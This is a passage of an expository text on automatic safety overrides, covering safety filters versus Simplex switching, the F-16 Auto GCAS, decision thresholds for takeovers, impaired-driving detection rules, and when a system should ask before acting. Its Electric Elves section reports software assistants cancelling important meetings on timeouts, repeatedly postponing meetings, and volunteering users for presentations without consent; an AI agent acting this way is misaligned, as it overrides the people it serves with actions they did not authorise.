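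Distance alone could not serve as *h* here. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so *u* would not appear in the condition and the filter would have nothing to adjust.

### Filtering compared with switching

With the same car and no delay, a Simplex switch would not intervene until 25 metres, when it would brake as hard as possible. The filter makes the smallest change it can at each moment, but it begins to limit this driver's acceleration at 70 metres, before a warning would have to sound. A gentle filter therefore also has to act on weak evidence, though a slight unwanted loss of acceleration matters less than unwanted full braking.

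Designers can choose *α* to make the intervention start early and gradually or late and abruptly. If α(h) were 2*h* instead of 0.5*h*, the filter would leave the driver's command unchanged until about 36 metres and then slow the car more sharply.

Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a vehicle accelerating towards a barrier. The Simplex versions jumped from full acceleration to full deceleration, while the filters eased off gradually and kept slightly farther from the limit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that rapid changes of command, or chatter, can wear out machinery and alarm passengers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, by contrast, lists chatter as a drawback of safety filters and a reason to prefer Simplex on systems with little computing power. Smoothness evidently depends on how engineers build each design,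 and a Simplex switch can reduce chatter by latching.

Filters usually need more computing power because they have to solve an optimisation problem repeatedly. It can also be very hard to find a suitable *h* for a complex machine.

Another advantage of switching is that the backup can perform one fixed manoeuvre that a human operator already knows, whereas a filter's command changes with the situation. Hobbs and colleagues report that people trust manoeuvres that are easy to understand and match their training. The US Air Force took this approach in the system that now protects many of its fighter pilots.

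### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity (9 g) over the Arizona desert. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted "recover" three times over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

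No warning could have saved him, because pilots who lose consciousness from high g stay unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Amy Burns, who managed the Auto GCAS programme, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had already fitted the F-16 with six different warning systems without changing its accident rate per flight hour. Some warned so early that annoyed pilots ignored them or switched them off, a problem similar to that of the 55-metre warning.

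Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation give the aircraft's position, and the software scans the map ahead and draws a profile of the highest points. It also continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now. When that path, with a safety buffer, touches the terrain profile, the software predicts a crash and starts the recovery. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g.

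Auto GCAS is thus a Simplex system that uses simulation to test whether the aircraft can still recover. A pilot can dive straight at a mountain without triggering a takeover, as long as the recovery path still clears the mountain.

**What its designers put first.** The system has three requirements, in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* A recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when equipment it relies on has failed.
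2. *Do not interfere.* It must stay out of the way during landings, low-level flying, combat manoeuvres and close formation flying.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

Preventing collisions comes last in the collision avoidance system's priorities, and Hobbs and colleagues say that this order proved critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision coming, would probably make pilots turn the system off. A system that intervened more readily could therefore have saved fewer lives.

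In 1995, researchers studied how late an automatic recovery must start to avoid interfering with the pilot. They had pilots fly at the ground at various speeds and angles and pull out when they felt they had to. The researchers measured "time available", the seconds left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Air Force Magazine reports that the designers set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left.

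Before the takeover, arrowheads converge on the pilot's display and an alarm sounds. The pilot can still interrupt the recovery, start one by hand, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or turn the system off, so the system is closer to soft protection than to hard protection. A conscious pilot can also help with the recovery. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

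Auto GCAS gives back control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot may still be unconscious, but the monitor keeps running, so another dive should trigger another recovery.

### Its record

Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that tests of Auto GCAS ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. This is strong evidence that the system is reliable, but even if each fly-up was an independent and realistic trial, it doesn't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.18% at 95% confidence.

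The system entered service on F-16s in September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents, so one aircraft must have carried two people. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated. The Aviationist quotes a 2022 Air Force count of aircraft only, which lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

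Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains that the number of F-22 saves is disputed. The Air Force Safety Center counts three, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one, in which a disoriented pilot over Alaska had rolled nearly upside down in a dive. In one of the other two, the software sounded an alert but did not take over, and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The Safety Center counts this as a save because the pilot had not realised how low the aircraft was.

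Counting saves means judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive and harder when the pilot was conscious. The F-22 has a simpler version of the system, which reacts to a minimum altitude the pilot chooses instead of to the terrain. The Safety Center says this leaves more room for disagreement over what counts as a save.

The Air Force Research Laboratory says that flying into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths. Some F-16s went without it for years because their older flight computers were analogue and had no software to update.

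The US Navy and Marine Corps have since developed a related system for older F/A-18 Hornets. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the system levels the wings, pulls up and returns control at a safe altitude. Testers covered 177 test points, and one squadron made 16 flights over flat desert and mountains to check for false activations. The Navy expected to introduce the system in 2026. The article also reports that newer Navy jets will get Auto GCAS. In a statement from NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation command, test director Ken Endicott cautioned that the Hornet system "doesn't replace disciplined flight planning and conduct".

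### When the backup has no safe action

The pull-up that saves an F-16 might not save a heavily loaded C-130 transport plane, which may be unable to climb over the mountain ahead. Burns suggested that turning to the side might work better for such an aircraft. Designers can also give a system several backup manoeuvres and have it take over only when just one of them would still work. This interferes less with the operator, but it leaves no alternative if that last manoeuvre fails.

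A safety filter can run into the same difficulty when no available command satisfies its condition, such as when a gust of wind pushes a drone outside the recoverable states. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend giving filters a backup controller as well. If a collision is unavoidable, the best action may be the one that does the least damage, which may not be steering back towards the safe region.

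### When the model is wrong

The mathematical guarantees apply to a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. Suppose the car in the braking example is on a wet road and can brake at only 5 m/s² instead of 8. It needs 4 + 40 = 44 metres to stop. If the system still waits until the obstacle is 29 metres away before taking over, the car will hit it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h.

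The designers could assume a wet road at all times, but the car would then brake 15 metres too early on a dry one. They could also have the system estimate the road's grip, but this adds another measurement that may be wrong. A more general method is to calculate a range of possible futures instead of one, and to override the operator if any of them would break the requirement. The wider the range, the earlier the override and the more often it will be unnecessary. Predictions also tend to be less accurate further into the future, so a backup that takes a long time to reach safety is harder to rely on.

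Faulty data can make the rescue itself dangerous. If the F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its own components and their data, and it will not act if it finds a failure in equipment it needs. This prevents a disastrous recovery but leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears.

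### When two requirements demand opposite actions

If an F-16 has one backup for avoiding the ground and another for avoiding other aircraft, each might be correct about its own hazard and still cause an accident. Pulling up to avoid the ground could send the F-16 into an aircraft above it, and diving to avoid that aircraft could send it into the ground.

One solution is to keep the monitors and backups separate and have the switch handle the most urgent danger first, much as a human pilot would. Keeping them separate makes each part easier to check and replace. However, Hobbs and colleagues point out that the system may then break one requirement to meet another. For example, a drone that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace might climb first and cross the boundary while climbing.

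The other solution is a single system that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying both requirements. The Air Force Research Laboratory built one by combining Auto GCAS with a system for avoiding mid-air collisions. The mid-air system chooses from nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down to pass below the other aircraft and locking the controls so that the pilot cannot turn into its path. The combined system rules out any manoeuvre that would fly the aircraft into the ground. An integrated system can find better solutions, but Hobbs and colleagues say that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

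The combined system worked in flight tests in 2017, but it depends on aircraft continually exchanging their positions and planned manoeuvres, and the data link used in the tests was not suitable for operational use. Burns said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, written before further tests planned for summer 2022, that the system was otherwise ready but still lacked a fast, encrypted link.

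## How sure must the system be before it takes control?

Auto GCAS can wait until a crash is almost certain, but most monitors have to act on weaker evidence. Their designers must choose how probable a violation has to be before the system takes control. The right threshold depends on how much harm a needless override would do compared with a missed one.

### The override threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the violation is real, given everything the monitor has measured. Let *G* be the loss that a takeover avoids if the violation is real, and *C* the cost of a takeover if it is not. On average a takeover does more good than harm when

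pG > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to:

**override when p > C ÷ (C + G)**

If the two losses are equal, the system should act only when a violation is more likely than not. If *G* is 99 times *C*, a probability just above 1% is enough. A life-support controller can switch on a spare fan on weak evidence, because a mistake would waste only a little electricity. Much stronger evidence is needed to shut down a ship's engine in a narrow channel, where doing so may cause a collision.

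*G* is usually smaller than the full harm of the violation, because the operator might have prevented that harm anyway. If *L* is the full harm, *s* the probability that a takeover prevents it, and *q* the probability that the operator would prevent it unaided, then:

G = (s − q) × L

The table takes a takeover that always works (s = 1), a harm of 1,000 and a false takeover that costs 1.

| Chance that the operator acts in time, *q* | *G* | Override when *p* exceeds |
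|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 50% |

An unconscious pilot belongs in the top row and an attentive one near the bottom. When *q* is greater than *s*, *G* is negative, and the system should leave the operator alone even if it is certain of the violation.

As time runs out, *q* falls, as it does between 55 and 29 metres in the earlier braking example, and this lowers the threshold. Waiting also improves the evidence, but eventually the takeover starts to come too late and *s* drops.

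### Why most alarms about rare events are false

The probability *p* is easy to confuse with the monitor's accuracy. Consider a monitor that detects 99% of real violations and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe checks. It sounds reliable, but how often its alarms are right also depends on the base rate, the frequency of real violations among all checks. If there is one violation in every 100,000 checks, ten million checks would turn out roughly like this:

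| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No violation | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms are correct, so *p* after an alarm is about 1%.

The system may still be right to act on its alarms, depending on how large *G* is relative to *C*. If *G* is 1,000 times *C*, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the system should act on every alarm. With *C* set to 1, the takeovers avoid losses of 99,000 and cause losses of 10,000. If *G* is only 10 times *C*, the threshold is about 9%, and the system should not act, because the takeovers would cause losses of 10,000 to avoid losses of 990. The losses avoided equal the losses caused when *G* is about 101 times *C*.

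The same reasoning applies to individual readings. With this base rate, a reading justifies an override if it is more than 99,999 × *C* ÷ *G* times as likely during a violation as when there is no violation. That threshold is about 100 when *G* is 1,000 times *C*, and about 10,000 when *G* is 10 times *C*. The alarm in the example is 990 times as likely during a violation, so it justifies an override in the first case but falls far short in the second.

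A second monitor of the same quality can make up the difference. If both must agree and their errors are independent, the pair raises a false alarm once in a million safe checks, and about 91% of its alarms are right. The pair detects 98% of violations, instead of 99% for one monitor. But if a tenth of each monitor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, only about 9% of the joint alarms are right, just below the threshold for the low-stakes case.

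The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system checks. A monitor that checks ten times a second, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, raises one false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The false alarms would probably come in clusters, because successive readings tend to be similar, but designers still need to know whether a quoted rate is per check, per hour or per journey.

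### Comparing a warning with a takeover

Inagaki and Sheridan's probability model separates the computer's assessment of the traffic from its assessment of the driver. In the braking case, U means that the traffic is actually unsafe, and NA means that the driver is taking no action. Quotation marks indicate the computer's assessment, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe when it is unsafe.

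A warning prevents the accident only if the computer makes both judgements correctly and the driver then responds:

**P(warning works) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts | warning)**

Automatic braking does not need the last step:

**P(takeover works) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)**

Inagaki and Sheridan left the equations in symbols. As an illustration, suppose that the computer detects 95% of dangerous situations, correctly recognises an inactive driver 99% of the time, and gets a response to 70% of its warnings:

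- warning: 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.66
- takeover: 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94

In 1,000 emergencies with an inactive driver, the takeover would prevent about 280 more accidents than the warning. In this model, the takeover can never prevent fewer accidents than the warning, because the warning's equation is the same except for an extra factor that cannot exceed one. This result follows from the model's assumptions, two of which deserve a closer look.

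**Independent errors.** Inagaki and Sheridan assume that mistakes about the traffic and mistakes about the driver are independent. With the numbers above, this assumption hardly matters for accident prevention, because the probability that both judgements are right must lie between 0.94 and 0.95 however the errors are related.

The assumption that errors are independent matters much more for false alarms in the lane-change case, where the computer has to infer what the driver intends. If the driver is staying in lane and the next lane is clear, the computer intervenes only if it wrongly infers that the driver intends to change lanes and also detects a vehicle that isn't there. Inagaki and Sheridan consider this combination negligible if the two errors are independent. With a 5% chance of the first error and a 1% chance of the second, both would happen together 0.05% of the time. If one fault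 caused both errors, they could happen together up to 1% of the time, twenty times as often.

The model assumes that braking for a real danger always prevents the accident, and that a warned driver who acts always prevents it too. On a wet road, however, the brakes may not stop the car in time, while a driver warned early might have steered around the obstacle. In the example, the takeover would lose its advantage if automatic braking prevented only 70% of the crashes it responded to and warned drivers who acted always succeeded.

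Suppose the computer recognises 80% of drivers' intentions to change lanes and 95% of dangers in the next lane. Hard protection then succeeds 76% of the time. Soft protection succeeds 68% of the time if 90% of drivers yield to it, and a warning succeeds 53% of the time if 70% of drivers heed it.

In the model, a warning and a takeover are equally likely to be wrong because the same judgements trigger both, but the consequences differ. A needless warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, whereas a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Soft protection, which a driver can push through, gives up part of *G* to reduce *C*.

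Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily reduce false alarms. Engineers tend to be cautious and accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers. Drivers also differ in skill and in how they see risk, so a single alarm threshold will seem wrong to some of them.

When a warning is available, comparing a takeover with doing nothing sets the threshold too low. Take a crash that costs 1,000, a false braking that costs 10 and a false warning that costs 1, with drivers who respond to 70% of warnings. If both remedies work:

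- a warning is better than silence when *p* exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 700), or 0.14%;
- a takeover is better than silence when *p* exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 1,000), or 1%;
- a takeover is better than a warning when *p* exceeds 9 ÷ (9 + 300), or 2.9%.

At a probability of 2%, braking is better than doing nothing, but a warning is better than both. The last threshold depends on the differences between braking and warning. Braking does 9 more units of harm when it is wrong and prevents 300 more when it is right. If the driver has no time left to respond, a warning is useless and the threshold for braking returns to 1%.

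### Cars that stop an impaired person from driving

In November 2021, the US Congress ordered a new kind of override for passenger cars. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act gave the Secretary of Transportation three years to issue a safety standard requiring technology that can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when the driver is impaired. The technology may detect impairment from the driver's performance, measure whether blood alcohol has reached the legal limit, or do both. It must work without any action by the driver, unlike the ignition interlocks that courts already impose on many convicted drunk drivers, which require a breath sample.

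The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, missed the deadline. The act allows up to three more years and requires annual reports on the delay. The latest report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), explains that current detectors still have an unacceptably high error rate around the legal limit. Two reviews the agency published in 2024 found no commercially available technology that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Breath and touch sensors are still in development. Most in-car cameras are used to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness, and NHTSA had already said that distinguishing one kind of impairment from another was an unsolved problem.

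The potential benefit is large. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver whose blood alcohol was at or above the limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre. NHTSA judges alcohol to be a cause in 94% of such crashes and puts the social cost of the resulting deaths at about $165 billion.

Most trips are sober, so even a small error rate would stop many sober drivers. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. But 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million, and the agency does not explain why its figure is lower. At a 0.1% error rate, someone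 who drives sober three times a day would be wrongly stopped about once a year.

These figures also allow a rough test of the override rule. Dividing $165 billion by 127 million episodes gives an average loss of about $1,300 per impaired trip, which can stand in for *G*. The last column of the table shows how much a wrongly blocked trip could cost, on average, before the blocks did more harm than good.

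| Accuracy for sober and impaired drivers | Sober trips blocked per year | Share of blocks that are correct | Highest acceptable *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 5% | about $70 |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 36% | about $730 |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 85% | about $7,300 |

At 99.9% accuracy, nearly two in three blocks would stop a sober driver. The rule could still favour the system, because many people might put the cost of a cancelled trip well below $730. At 99%, the case is much weaker. NHTSA has not settled on the accuracy it would require, and says it knows of no technology claimed to come anywhere close to 99.9%.

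The calculation is crude. The figures come from three different years, and $1,300 leaves out injuries and damaged vehicles, which would raise *G*. It also assumes that blocked drivers don't take an older car instead, which would lower *G*. The most doubtful assumption may be that every sober driver runs the same risk of a false positive. A breath sensor is more likely to misjudge someone just under the limit than someone who has drunk nothing, so if few people drive near the limit, errors could be far fewer than the table suggests. Blocking a driver just under the limit would also prevent some danger, even though it is legally a mistake.

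Interlocks are easier to defend for people with an impaired-driving conviction, partly because these drivers are more likely to drive impaired. If one in 100 of their trips would otherwise involve impairment, about 91% of the blocks made by a device with 99.9% accuracy would be correct, compared with 36% among drivers in general.

The threshold also depends on when the car detects the problem. NHTSA thinks that preventing the car from moving is likely to be effective if the car detects the problem before the trip begins, but that stopping it in its lane once it is on the road "may lead to significant unintended consequences". A false positive at 100 km/h could cause a crash, so *C* is much higher than in a driveway. *G* may be lower too, because stopping a drunk driver in a traffic lane replaces one danger with another. A car could therefore reasonably refuse to start on weaker evidence than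 it would need to stop on a motorway.

The plan was still unsettled in late 2026. In January the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against a ban on spending money to carry out the mandate, according to House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reports that in June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to pass a transport funding bill containing a similar ban. The corresponding Senate bill was still a committee draft on 16 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development*, 2026). As of 24 October, NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule, according to Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

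### When people disagree about the losses

The override rule requires numbers for *C* and *G*, and the dispute over impaired driving is largely about those numbers. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the law will save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. That is about four fifths of the 2023 deaths, so saving that many lives presumably requires nearly every car on the road to have a working system. Fix's column emphasizes the sober drivers whom the technology could strand.

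Part of the disagreement is about harms that are hard to price. Opponents describe the law as a threat to privacy and call the technology a "kill switch". MADD replies that the law does not authorise tracking, data sharing or remote shutdown by the government or anyone else. An opponent could accept all of that and still object to a car that checks whether its owner is fit to drive. A sober driver is harmed by a false positive, while the benefit of a correct block goes partly to strangers on the same road. A rule that adds up all the losses treats this as a fair exchange, but some people will disagree that it is fair.

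Even where everyone agrees on what counts, a rare disaster can raise the average harm well above the typical harm. If a false braking usually does 1 unit of harm but one in 1,000 causes a crash that does 5,000, the average *C* is about 6. Designers who judged by the typical case would put *C* at 1 and set the threshold far too low. When the system wrongly blocks a car, the rare disaster might be a family unable to drive away from a wildfire.

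### When the probabilities are poorly known

The earlier example assumed a base rate of exactly one violation in 100,000 checks. In practice, a designer might have seen three violations in 300,000 checks, which gives the same estimate but with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 per 100,000. The share of alarms that are correct could then be from 0.2% to 2.8%.

Whether this matters depends on the stakes. If *G* is 1,000 times *C*, the whole range lies above the threshold and the system should act. If *G* is 10 times *C*, the whole range lies below the threshold. If *G* is 100 times *C*, the threshold of about 1% falls inside the range, and three past violations are too few to determine whether the system should act.

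The false-alarm rate is the easiest of the three quantities to measure, because safe operation is plentiful. Engineers can run the monitor for months without connecting it to the controls and count how often it would have intervened. The detection rate is harder because measuring it requires violations. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 99% of them, engineers need about 300 test violations with no misses. Few operators will ever see 300 real violations, so most of the tests have to be staged or simulated, and the result holds only as far as these tests resemble real violations.

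The right threshold can change after the system enters service, because all three quantities can change. A detector tuned on one group of drivers may make more mistakes with another, and a snowy winter may alter both the sensor's errors and the number of real dangers.

### How false alarms change people's behaviour

The warning example assumed a constant response rate of 70%, but drivers learn from the warnings they get. When only 1% of warnings are right, a driver hears about a hundred false ones for every real one. If that driver came to respond to only 30% of warnings, the warning's success rate would fall from 66% to 28%. False alarms therefore annoy drivers and also lead them to ignore real warnings.

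Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, points out that a driver may disregard a warning because of a reasonable but wrong interpretation. After a hundred false alarms, for example, a driver could very reasonably assume that a correct warning is another malfunction.

False alarms only partly explain why drivers disregard warnings, since drivers in the simulator experiments described earlier disregarded some warnings from a computer that never erred. Those experiments cannot show how many more warnings drivers would disregard if the computer were often wrong.

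A takeover does not need the driver's response, so in the model its success rate stays at 94% regardless of earlier false alarms, as long as the system is switched on. If 30% of drivers turned it off, its overall success rate would fall to 66%, the same as that of a warning that nobody turns off and 70% of drivers heed. The threshold should therefore account for the protection that may be lost in a later emergency if a false takeover leads the operator to disable the system, which makes *C* larger than the immediate inconvenience. The F-16 pilot who expected a single false fly-up to make pilots turn off Auto GCAS was describing this loss of protection.

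Emergency systems are especially prone to this problem because people seldom see them work. Inagaki contrasts them with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead and which drivers can watch every day. A driver may never experience justified emergency braking. If only 1% of activations are justified, the first one a driver experiences has a 99% chance of being unjustified, and it may be the only evidence the driver ever gets of how well the system works.

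People can also trust a system too much. Inagaki distinguishes overtrust, the mistaken belief that a system is trustworthy, from overreliance, the decision to depend on it because of that belief. Someone whose monitor almost never misses a danger can come to treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety. When Inagaki wrote, Japanese regulators feared that drivers would stop watching the road if cars handled every emergency, so manufacturers had designed automatic braking to soften collisions instead of avoiding them.

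Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on emergency braking in this way. He argued that the system acts too briefly for drivers to do anything useful with the attention they save, and that depending on it would risk their lives. His argument is theoretical, and it leaves out the time before an emergency. A driver who expects the system to step in could look at a phone for the whole journey.

Such overreliance would distort the override rule. Less attentive drivers get into danger more often, which raises *p*, and are less likely to save themselves, which raises *G*. Both changes make takeovers easier to justify, even if the drivers were safer before they had the system.

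## Should the system ask first, and how does it give control back?

A system that detects a problem can ask the operator for a decision and act alone only if no answer comes. This is a middle option between warning the operator and taking over. Its designers have to decide how long the system should wait and what it should do if nobody replies.

### The Electric Elves

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California gave members of their own group software assistants called the Electric Elves. Each assistant, named Friday, tracked its user's location and could postpone meetings, volunteer the user to give a presentation, and order lunch. Friday often couldn't predict whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but constant questions would have been a nuisance.

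*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes the first version, which learned from its user's answers. It used one set of rules to predict what the user would choose and another to predict whether the user would want to be asked. In a two-week trial with five people, one user's assistant stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. Another user chose differently from one meeting to the next. That user's assistant kept making errors, and the user gave it no autonomy.

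The rules set no limit on waiting. If they told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, list what went wrong once the system was running day and night:

- One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director.
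- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.
- One volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The rules had generalised too far from a few examples, and they ignored how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly cancelling a meeting does more harm than wrongly postponing it, but the rules treated both as ordinary predictions. They also handled each decision separately, so a reasonable five-minute delay could be repeated all afternoon. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe accept that the rules might eventually have avoided such errors, but only after training on a very large amount of data.

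### How long to wait for an answer

Their alternative was a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that hand a decision to someone or buy more time for it. In their notation, H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". The letter D stands for a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. The best strategy depends on four things:

- how good each party's decision is likely to be, including the cost of mistakes;
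- how likely a reply is by any given moment;
- how much it costs to keep everyone waiting;
- how much it costs to buy time, and how much time that buys.

The best moment to stop waiting follows from the first three. Let *Q_H* and *Q_A* be the average value of the human's and the agent's decisions, *r* the chance per minute that a person who has not yet replied will do so, and *W′(t)* the cost of one more minute's wait after *t* minutes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

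**r × (Q_H − Q_A) > W′(t)**

The left-hand side is what another minute is likely to gain, and the right-hand side is what it costs.

Suppose the human's decision is worth 100 and the agent's 40, and keeping a meeting waiting for *t* minutes subtracts *t*². A user at a desk took five minutes to reply on average, so the reply rate *r* is 0.2 per minute, and waiting another minute has an expected gain of 0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12. Waiting also loses value at a rate of 2*t* per minute, which reaches 12 after six minutes, so Friday should then stop waiting and decide.

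The table compares four strategies. In the last column, Friday first postpones the meeting by 15 minutes. Postponing carries a penalty of 10, but nobody then loses anything by waiting until the new time.

| Average time to reply | Best time to stop waiting | Act at once | Ask and wait for ever | Ask, then act | Postpone, ask, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 40 | 98 | 98 | 90 |
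| 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 40 | 50 | 65 | 88 |
| 1 hour | 30 seconds | 40 | −7,100 | 40 | 43 |
| 10 hours | 3 seconds | 40 | −719,900 | 40 | 31 |

Postponing helps most in the middle rows, because someone who replies within a minute doesn't need the extra time, and someone who takes ten hours probably won't reply within 15 minutes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe found the same pattern in their model.

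The example also shows that a fixed time limit can work well for some users and badly for others. Waiting five minutes scores 65 when the user is at a desk, which is almost the best possible score. The same limit scores 21 for users on a handheld device, who took an hour on average to answer, and that is worse than not asking.

In the model, if each minute of waiting does as much harm as the last and the chance of a reply stays constant, the case for waiting never changes, so a system that was right to ask should wait indefinitely. It has reason to take the decision back only when delay becomes more harmful, a reply becomes less likely, or the human's advantage over the system shrinks.

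In life support, delay may do almost no harm until a deadline and enormous harm afterwards. In the earlier carbon dioxide example, the remedy had to start within 18 minutes, so a controller could ask the crew immediately and wait until shortly before the deadline to act alone. A car's controller has no time to ask the driver when the car is 29 metres from an obstacle.

### What the later method changed

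The researchers replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations a system can be in and the probability that each action will lead from one situation to another. A computer works out the best action in every situation, taking later consequences into account. For each meeting, Friday's model had 2,800 situations, which differed in several ways, including the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied.

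Because the model accounted for later consequences, it scored one long postponement higher than several short ones, and it did not allow a fourth postponement. Cancelling a meeting by mistake was a serious error, so Friday asked before cancelling. It could also change its strategy when the user left the office. Users could add their own prohibitions, and some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime.

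The assistants ran from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without being told to. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe report that none of the earlier disasters happened again. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the ten users belonged to one research group, which included the researchers, and there was no comparison group. The researchers also assumed in their model that a user who replied was always right.

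Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, a retrospective reproduced under *Electric Elves* (2008) in the AI Incident Database, lists privacy and social norms among the problems the project had not anticipated.

The elaborate method was not always necessary. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would give a presentation, and the circumstances hardly varied between auctions. The auctions lasted days, and three lines of code that asked, waited and then acted closed them within a few hours of when the full model did.

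### Treating silence as yes or as no

The flying robot that checked a suspicious temperature sensor in an earlier example had a simpler way of dealing with permission. Dorais and Nicewarner let the user choose one of seven settings for each kind of decision:

| Setting | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Prevent command | Does not allow the action at all |
| Suppress | Decides without telling the user |
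| Exec notify | Decides, and tells the user when it acts |
| Plan notify | Decides, and tells the user when it plans the action and again when it acts |
| Request approval, default positive | Asks, and treats silence as yes |
| Request approval, default negative | Asks, and treats silence as no |
| Prevent decision, permit command | Leaves the decision to the user, but obeys a command |

The two approval settings differ only when the user doesn't answer in time, which may be when the choice matters most.

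Treating silence as a yes is dangerous when the action could do serious harm and the operator may not have seen the question. If a radio link fails, the system will count every request sent over it as approved. The Friday agent that cancelled the weekly research meeting had, in effect, treated five minutes of silence as a yes.

Treating silence as a refusal is dangerous when the emergency may prevent the operator from answering. A crew overcome by bad air can't approve the release of oxygen. An automatic landing system, such as the one that landed a King Air in 2025, also has to allow for a silent pilot being unconscious.

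Silence can also be evidence. Suppose that a monitor puts the probability of dangerous air at 20%. A healthy crew member fails to answer within a minute 10% of the time, but someone breathing dangerous air fails to answer 80% of the time. After a minute without an answer, the probability of danger is

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

That may be enough to cross the override threshold. But if the intercom is broken, silence is equally likely whether the air is good or bad, and the probability stays at 20%. A system that acts on silence therefore needs to check that its question arrived.

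Designers can also set a different default for each action. A controller waiting for permission to shut down a laboratory could switch on a spare fan in the meantime, because running a fan unnecessarily does little harm and the fan is easy to switch off. For the same reasons, a system could postpone a meeting instead of cancelling it.

### When human and machine fight over the controls

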